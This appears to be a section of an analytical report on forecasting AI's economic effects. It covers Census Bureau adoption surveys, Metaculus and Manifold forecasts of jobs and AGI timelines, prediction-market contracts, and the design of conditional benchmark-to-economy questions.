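The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers provide a useful starting forecast. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared these expectations with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% did so by the second quarter of 2026. More recent plans may have been too modest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees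 Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI in the surveys from December to early May, and the share using AI had already passed that range by October.

### Hours of work

The expert panel also forecasts the share of US work hours that generative AI assists, which was 4.1% in November 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 18% in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The question will be resolved using a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study chosen by a panel the institute appoints. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies the question. Its prices imply a median between 20% and 25%, but only a handful of people have traded.

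The share of work hours that involve AI measures the extent of use better than a count of firms using AI does, but it can fall when AI becomes more capable. Suppose a company's staff work 100 hours a week, 20 of them with AI. If AI then takes over 10 of those 20 hours completely, staff work 90 hours, 10 of them with AI. The share drops from 20% to 11%, although AI is doing more of the work. A forecaster interested in work that AI does unattended needs a different measure.

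Workers answering surveys may also not notice the AI in their ordinary software. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts the share of US workers using AI daily at 15% in May 2026. The 41 forecasters on one Metaculus question expect 53% in 2030, but the 12 on Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily* expect 71% in 2029. Small differences in wording may explain some of that gap. The rest is probably because two small groups happened to hold different views.

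### Jobs

The Metaculus hub has the largest set of forecasts about AI and employment. Each published figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. As of 18 October 2026, Metaculus gave these changes in employment relative to 2025:

| Group | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Middle half of the forecast distribution, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US workers | -0.7% | -3.3% | -12.8% to +3.5% |
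| Software developers | -6.6% | -11.0% | -31.1% to +6.2% |
| Financial specialists | -3.7% | -12.9% | -31.6% to +3.7% |
| Registered nurses | +8.3% | +13.3% | +1.0% to +30.9% |

Forecasters have become less pessimistic about the most threatened occupations. When the hub opened, they expected the three worst-hit groups to shrink by an average of 17.2% by 2035, according to Metaculus. In October, the three lowest median forecasts averaged a decline of 11.4%. The forecast ranges are still so wide that an increase in the number of software developers would not be very surprising.

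The occupational figures come from an annual survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which advises caution when using it to study trends. If the BLS reclassifies jobs, Metaculus will convert the new data back to the 2025 categories. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to decide how many of the workers in a new category used to be "software developers". The data are also slow to appear. *How many people will work in these AI-automatable jobs in the US* (odelaney and PeterWildeford, 2024) covers employment in May 2025 but was scheduled to resolve in May 2026.

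Employment can also react slowly to a technology that works. One forecaster on the hub points out that employment in photo processing took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made most of the work obsolete. In other occupations, lower costs may create enough new demand to raise employment. A jobs forecast therefore depends on assumptions about demand, regulation, retirement and recessions as well as AI.

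To isolate AI's effect, Metaculus compares its forecast with the BLS projection that total employment will grow by about 3% over a decade. The expert panel's forecast for white-collar jobs shows a similar gap, with 2% growth by 2030 compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Metaculus's comparison assumes that its forecasters would agree with the BLS projection if not for AI, but nobody has checked this.

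Hiring might react sooner than total employment. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023, but 7% when the panel was surveyed in late 2025. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% through 2040. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, and the share alone won't show which explanation is right.

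### Tests built from paid projects

The Remote Labor Index falls between a benchmark and an economic statistic. Its latest top score, 15.8%, dates from July 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* is a market on the highest official score by the end of the year. Early in 2026, its prices implied a median of about 30%. If the developers publish a successor of comparable scope, the market will use the newest version. This lets the market continue if the index is replaced, but a harder set of projects could lower the result without any change in the systems.

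The index is less exposed to recessions and hiring fashions than the other outcomes are. In return, it leaves out whether anyone buys the work. Each outcome needs a different safeguard in its resolution rules:

| Outcome | When the result appears | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | At any time through leaks, or quarterly once a company is public | Name the measure and the document |
| Firms using AI | Within weeks | Quote the survey question, and fix in advance what happens if it changes |
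| Hours assisted | When researchers repeat the study | Name a substitute study |
| Jobs in an occupation | About a year later | Fix the list of occupations and the classification |
| Paid-project tests | When the developers test a new system | Fix the version and the spending limit |

### Contracts on jobs and adoption

Exchanges offer contracts on unemployment, but the amounts traded are small for a subject of such general interest. *AI Employment Futures*, a personal forecasting site, listed $189,000 of trading on Kalshi's unemployment contracts and $64,000 on Polymarket's in spring 2026. These contracts cover unemployment from any cause, so a rising price could just mean that traders expect a recession.

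More specialised contracts, on AI adoption, may be coming. On 31 August 2026, PYMNTS (2026), a publisher of payments news and research, announced an exclusive two-year partnership with the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com to offer them through a platform called OG Prediction Markets. According to *The AI Prediction Market*, PYMNTS's research arm has measured adoption among consumers and companies for nearly 30 months, and the contracts will be settled using its new monthly or quarterly results.

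A copy of the PYMNTS page from 3 September still described the contract titles as "review placeholders" and left the rules on who may trade to a later legal review. There was no sign of a price or a settled contract. It is unconfirmed whether trading has started since.

PYMNTS calls its measurements independent, but it helped create the market and benefits if people trade in it. Its researchers will presumably see each result before traders do. A careful trader would want the questionnaire, sample size and release time in writing, and a ban on trading by anyone who sees the results early.

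### General AI as a bundle of tests

Some forecasters try to capture economic importance by asking when "general" AI will arrive. The two best-known questions are on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted the easier one. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria:

| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
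| Conversation | Pass for human in a test like the one for the Loebner silver prize | Pass a two-hour test with hostile questioning, including images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to | 90% on average on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | Top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level problems in the programming test APPS, at the first attempt |
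| Action | Visit all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

Requiring all four criteria together pushes the resolution date later. If each criterion has an independent 90% chance of an accepted demonstration by some date, the chance that all four do is only 66%. A single criterion can delay resolution because it is the hardest to meet or because nobody bothers to test it.

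The conversation test for weakly general AI is hard to run because the Loebner contest no longer takes place, so somebody has to stage an equivalent. The pronoun test and the SAT math test are much easier to run, although models may have seen the questions in training. An AI company has little to gain by proving that its model can finish the video game, which dates from 1984, within a set playing time.

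In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that AI had passed every test except the game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the pronoun test and GPT-4 with the SAT. However, the question requires a single system to pass all the tests. A newer model could probably repeat the earlier results, but someone would have to run all the tests on it.

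For the harder question, several models already score above 90% on MMLU, although a faulty answer key in one subject could still keep a model from meeting the 75% minimum. The programming test is a routine computer exercise, but assembling the car requires robot hands as well as a capable model. The long conversation requires judges who know how to recognize a machine.

The forecasts have moved in opposite directions. These are the medians that Metaculus displayed on various dates, including two for the harder question from copies kept by the Longterm Wiki:

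| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over the year to July 2026, the median date for the easier question moved later by almost 16 months. The median for the harder question moved earlier by eight months between October and July, which suggests that forecasters had not lost confidence in AI.

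Much of the delay is arithmetic. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. With straight lines between those points, about 36% of the probability fell before 26 July 2026. Those dates passed without a resolution. If forecasters had simply removed them and kept the rest of the distribution, the new median would have been in mid-2029. The actual median was about ten months earlier than that, so forecasters seem to have become somewhat more optimistic about the time remaining. (The calculation assumes that no system released before July 2026 will later turn out to have qualified.)

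It is less clear why nothing had resolved. The models may be unable to learn the game quickly enough, but it is at least as likely that they could and no one had demonstrated it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 make it doubtful that a 1984 game is far beyond the best systems, even if the game demands quicker reactions.

In October 2025, forecasters on a third Metaculus question expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the forecast date for the first "general" system. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, and only 332 people had answered the third question, but the three dates still don't form stages in one coherent forecast.

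The harder question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. It resolves to the date when the system and its abilities were first publicly described, so a vote in 2030 could resolve it to a date in 2027.

### Why the expert panel's answer is 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel a more economic definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

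This is 18 years later than Metaculus's median for the first general AI system, but the two questions have different criteria. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests and still be worse than the best tax lawyers, film editors and diplomats, or it could surpass them all but lack the robotic skill to build a model car, which Metaculus requires. The institute's definition is closer to useful work because it covers whole occupations, but it requires better performance than most paying customers ever get from a human.

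The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it exists. Roughly speaking, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%,$$

and a median without that assumption would be later than 2050. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate, since they may belong to different experts.) The settlement also depends on the panel's agreement, and experts may disagree about the best diplomats for a long time.

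Neither date helps the accounting firm much, because AI could do most of the firm's bookkeeping decades before any system meets the institute's definition of AGI, or long after one has passed the Metaculus tests.

### Joining a benchmark to an economic outcome

Conditional questions let a forecaster keep the early signal from a benchmark while also asking about the economy. Suppose $A$ is the benchmark result and $B$ the economic outcome. A conditional contract at price $\pi$ pays $1 if both happen and nothing if only $A$ happens. If $A$ fails, the buyer gets the price back. Before interest and fees, the expected profit is

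$$P(A)\,\big(P(B \mid A) - \pi\big),$$

so a trader has a reason to buy whenever the price is below the probability of $B$ given $A$. The first factor shows the weakness of such contracts. If $A$ has only a 10% chance, correcting a price that is 10 cents too low earns an expected 1 cent, and the trader's money is tied up in the meantime.

In a live Metaculus poll, *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, forecasters assume that AI benchmark scores stagnate. Their median forecast for the change in employment in 2035 is -0.8%, compared with -3.3% without that assumption. Metaculus presents such comparisons as a way to find out how much of the expected job loss comes from AI.

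That inference needs care because different people answered the two questions. Forecasts on a companion question, conditional on economic growth, show how much this could matter. One would expect employment to be higher if the economy grows, but the median forecast for 2030 is -1.4% conditional on growth and -0.7% without that condition. AI-driven growth with fewer workers could explain this, but so could a different mix of forecasters. Metaculus says it will publish a comparison, probably limited to the same professional forecasters.

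Even with identical forecasters, the difference between two conditional forecasts would not measure an effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an investment boom. In a boom, a benchmark has an 80% chance of saturating and AI use has a 60% chance of reaching some threshold. Without a boom, both chances are 20%. Suppose also that saturation itself has no influence on use. Then

$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{saturation}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 52\%,$$

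while the same calculation gives 28% if the benchmark doesn't saturate. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the boom. A bank that wants to predict AI use can rely on both figures. A government that pays laboratories to raise the benchmark score, hoping to increase AI use, will be disappointed.

Forecasters seem to have read the Metaculus question both ways. One professional assumed "all else somehow being equal (never mind how)", treating stagnation as the only change. Others listed a possible economic crash and a fall in the value of technology companies, which might accompany stagnation in the real world. Someone also noted that AI use could keep growing even if scores stopped rising, because today's models could become much cheaper.

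A pair of questions about paid projects and firms' use of AI could look like this:

Traders could bet on two conditional questions about whether at least 40% of US firms will be using AI in late 2028. The first applies if a system scores at least 50% on the Remote Labor Index by 31 December 2027, and the second applies if no system does. Only the question whose condition holds is scored, and traders in the other get their stakes back. Only official results on the 240 projects in use on 1 January 2027 count, with human evaluators and a limit of $150 a project, and the developers have until 31 March 2028 to publish them. The share of firms using AI is the average of the first six Census Bureau surveys that begin after 30 September 2028, as first published, and the Bureau must ask about AI use in "any" business function. Both questions are void if the developers withdraw this version of the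 index before the end of 2027 and no system has reached 50%, or if the Bureau changes its question and does not publish figures for the old wording.

Six surveys cover the Bureau's whole panel once. If the share of firms keeps rising at its pace since November 2025, it will be about 42% by then, close enough to the 40% threshold that the outcome is uncertain. The two voiding clauses are stricter than the rule in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which lets whoever resolves the market adjust the scores if their meaning changes. Allowing such adjustments would mean fewer voided questions, but traders would also have to predict how the resolver would make them.

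The organiser should ask the same people both questions and a third, unconditional question about the Census figure. If someone answers 60% and 45% to the first two, their third answer must lie between them. An answer of 35% would show that the forecaster had misread a question or had not thought the answers through. The organiser can catch this in 2027, long before the Bureau publishes the figure.
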